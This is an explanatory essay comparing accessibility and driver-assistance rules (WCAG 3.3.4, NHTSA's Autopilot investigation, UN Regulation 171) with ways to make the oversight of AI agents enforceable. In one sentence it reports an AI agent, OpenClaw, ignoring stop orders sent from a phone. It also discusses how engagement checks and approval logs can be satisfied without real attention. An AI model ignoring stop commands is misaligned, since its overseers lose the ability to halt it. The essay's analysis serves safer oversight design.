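WCAG criterion 3.3.4 specifies which actions are serious enough to need a check, a question the companies' guidance for agents leaves open. It covers web pages where people make legal commitments, pay money, or change or delete their stored data. The site must do at least one of three things: make the action reversible, check the entries for errors and let the user correct them, or let the user review and confirm everything before submitting it.

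This is a level AA criterion, so it is part of the accessibility laws. It lists the kinds of action it covers, so designers don't have to judge what is "high-stakes". They can also meet it by offering an undo option instead of a confirmation, which is consistent with Horvitz's calculation.

An airline can meet the criterion by showing a summary of the Lisbon flight before the "Pay" button. But if an agent books the flight, it reaches the summary and presses the button, so the airline complies even though the traveller has seen nothing. The rule could cover agents with a small change, requiring that the person paying, and not just whoever is operating the page, be able to review or reverse the purchase.

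### Most home pages still fail

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites each year. In 2019, 97.8% had detectable WCAG failures. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the share fell to 94.8% in 2025 and rose to 95.9% in 2026. The average number of errors per page also rose between 2025 and 2026, from 51 to 56.1. At the average rate of improvement since 2019, it would take about 350 years for all the home pages to be free of detectable failures.

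With a sample of a million pages, chance alone can't explain the latest rise of 1.1 percentage points, although changes in the list of popular sites may have contributed. Ott, however, suggests that a statistician would treat the rise as normal variation.

These figures do not measure lawbreaking, because the scan is worldwide, many of the sites have no legal duty to comply, and a single pale caption is enough for a page to fail. But the scan can also pass pages that should fail, because WebAIM's software can't detect every failure. It can find an image that has no text description for blind users, for example, but a person has to judge whether a description is accurate. *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026), from Accesibilidad en la Web, quotes the 2026 report as concluding that full conformance was "certainly lower than 4.1%".

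A testable criterion makes failures easy to count, but someone still has to act on them, and buyers could do more here. CEN's *Guidelines for public procurement of ICT products and services* (2026) advises public bodies on how to reward accessibility when choosing a supplier and how to verify that a product conforms.

### Advice on keeping drivers attentive

In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published voluntary guidelines on built-in car screens. They recommended that drivers be able to complete a task with glances of no more than about two seconds each and 12 seconds in total. The guidelines drew on earlier ones from the carmakers' own trade association. Although they set clear numerical limits and came from a powerful regulator, carmakers could ignore them because NHTSA had chosen not to make them a rule.

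In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, issued recommendations for systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It said these systems should monitor drivers, escalate their warnings and lock out drivers who ignore them.

The EU now requires new vehicles to monitor drivers for distraction, whether or not the car is helping to steer. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records a new UN regulation that copies the EU's approach.

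### The Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver's control is a switch. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They excluded 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. The rest fell into these groups:

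| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| The driver may have cancelled the steering by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | None listed |
| The crash involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system | 75 | 1 |
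| Other | 37 | None listed |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured at least 49. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those (54%), it was visible for at least five seconds before impact, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. Where records showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers had not braked or had braked less than a second before the crash.

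These drivers had satisfied Tesla's own engagement checks, which is the most troubling finding for anyone designing oversight. The car had evidence that somebody was supervising, much as an approval log shows that somebody clicked. NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to foreseeable misuse.

Autopilot's design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. It resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off if the driver persisted. In the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested, the automated steering paused and then resumed. An agent could likewise discourage a traveller from correcting a doubtful hotel choice if the correction cancelled the whole Lisbon booking.

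This evidence does not show that driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off airbags. But NHTSA still found a defect in the system, rather than blaming only the drivers, because there was a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided.

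### The recall and the follow-up inquiry

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla called the recall voluntary and conceded that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that added more alerts and checks. According to Tesla's description, quoted by Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

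The update reached 98.8% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures only installation, and drivers might pay no more attention than before.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy worked, citing 20 crashes involving updated cars and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had left some related updates out of the recall. More than two and a half years later, NHTSA appears not to have published an outcome.

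Separate inquiries cover Full Self-Driving. NHTSA moved one of them to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Ends Probe into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on. This doesn't establish that either system caused the crashes, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to find out.

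### UN Regulation 171, second by second

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations require approval before sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, sets the conditions for approving systems that help steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. (UNECE is the UN body that hosts the negotiations.)

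The car has to track both the driver's eyes and hands. Above 10 km/h, it must respond within these limits:

| Latest response | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request to the driver | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver's eyes are on the road |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Order to take control | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
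| Car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

If the car has to begin more than one such stop, the driver can't use the system again until restarting the car. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time, and overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift a 5 kg bag. The system is also off at the start of every drive, even if the driver left it on last time. Standing permissions for agents could expire in the same way.

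An inspector can test all of this with a stopwatch, but the limits are generous. A car at 130 km/h travels about 180 metres in five seconds and 650 metres in 18. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared could have crashed before the first required warning.

UNECE explains that "shall" marks a requirement that a system must always meet, "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it can't, and "shall be designed to" means that inspectors will have to examine the design because performance is hard to test directly. The warning times take a plain "shall", while the system only "shall be designed to" keep the driver engaged. The regulation is therefore stricter about the signals of attention than about attention itself. UNECE admits that current monitoring can't directly detect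 a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

Carmakers must notify the authority about serious crashes as soon as practical. At least once a year, they must also report figures such as the distance driven with the system on and how often it had to respond to an unresponsive driver. The authority can withdraw its approval if a car no longer meets the requirements.

### Less confirmation from drivers

The original regulation let a car propose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, but not begin it until the driver confirmed. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European road safety group ETSC, reports that a UN working party in January endorsed rules that let cars overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways. ETSC objects that drivers remain fully responsible for manoeuvres they did not choose, and that looking at the road does not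 prove they are ready to act.

Norway's representative also had reservations, welcoming better driver monitoring but warning that the changes might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. In April, a further proposal would have let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on some roads without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

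Anthropic made a similar trade in Claude Code when it replaced most approval prompts with automated checks. Unlike Anthropic, carmakers had to persuade governments to change the rule.

### Who is bound, and who wrote the rules

| Question | European Accessibility Act | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Businesses that offer the products and services it covers | Carmakers that want approval |
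| In what words? | Legal requirements, with numbered criteria in the standard | "shall", with two weaker forms |
| What test? | Pass-or-fail criteria, some of which software can check | Track and road tests, plus an audit of the design |
| Who checks? | National authorities | The approval authority |
| What happens on failure? | Penalties and orders under national law, though Denmark began with dialogue | No approval, or withdrawal of approval |

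The accessibility rules clearly derive from an industry body's guidelines, because they cite WCAG by name. The evidence is weaker for the driver-monitoring rules. UNECE cites an engineering association's standard to classify the systems it covers, but gives no source for the warning times. Its lock-out for drivers who ignore warnings resembles the insurers' 2020 recommendation, which came first, but the idea is obvious enough that UNECE could have reached it independently.

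### Which advice for agents could become a test

Several common pieces of advice could be rewritten in the style of WCAG or Regulation 171. The numbers here are invented.

| Advice | Pass-or-fail version | What a product could pass and still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let people stop the agent | Within two seconds of a stop command from any connected device, the agent starts no new action and lists what is unfinished | The payment has already gone through |
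| Ask before paying | Every payment matches a logged approval for the same amount and payee | The traveller approved without reading |
| Disclose that it is an agent | The first message to an outsider includes a notice | The outsider ignores the notice |
| Explain what the agent did | Each purchase links to the page on which the agent relied | The page was the wrong one |

The stop rule is the strongest candidate for an enforceable requirement. A tester can apply it to any agent, and such a test would have caught the fault Summer Yue described, in which OpenClaw ignored stop orders sent from a phone. The payment rule is just as easy to check but protects people less, because they readily approve what agents propose.

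"Appropriate trust" can't be rewritten this way. It means relying on the agent when it is right and checking when it is wrong. That depends on the agent's error rate, the task and the person, so an inspector can't verify it by looking at the screen. A regulator could choose a physical substitute, as UNECE did with the direction of a driver's gaze. For an agent, this might be a minimum time before the "Approve" button works. But some Tesla drivers passed their engagement checks and still crashed, and a traveller can look at something else during a five-second delay.

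A test with planted errors, which the draft European standard might require, would be better because a product can pass or fail it. However, it would measure a group of testers, not the traveller booking late at night.

### Who would apply the test

Regulation 171 works because the approval authority can keep a car off the market. Nobody has to approve an AI travel agent before its developer sells it. Purchasing requirements helped WCAG, and any ministry could already require a stop control in the agents it buys. But there is no shared, numbered list of criteria for agents that buyers can cite, so each would have to write its own, and suppliers would face a different test from every customer. An industry consortium could write a shared list without any legal power, as the W3C did with WCAG.

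There is also no record of the harm agents cause. Of the 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed, 510 came from a standing order that requires companies to report them, and the cars' cameras and logs helped to show what had happened. When an agent books the wrong date, the traveller usually pays for another ticket and no regulator hears about it. Accessibility became law without a count of injuries, but disabled people had organisations campaigning for them and a strong claim under discrimination law, and people who lose €412 to a booking error have neither.

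Developers of agents could start keeping better records before a disaster happens. They could follow the example of Regulation 171's annual reports and publish how often users pressed stop, how often the agent stopped in time, and how many purchases users later disputed per 10,000 bookings.
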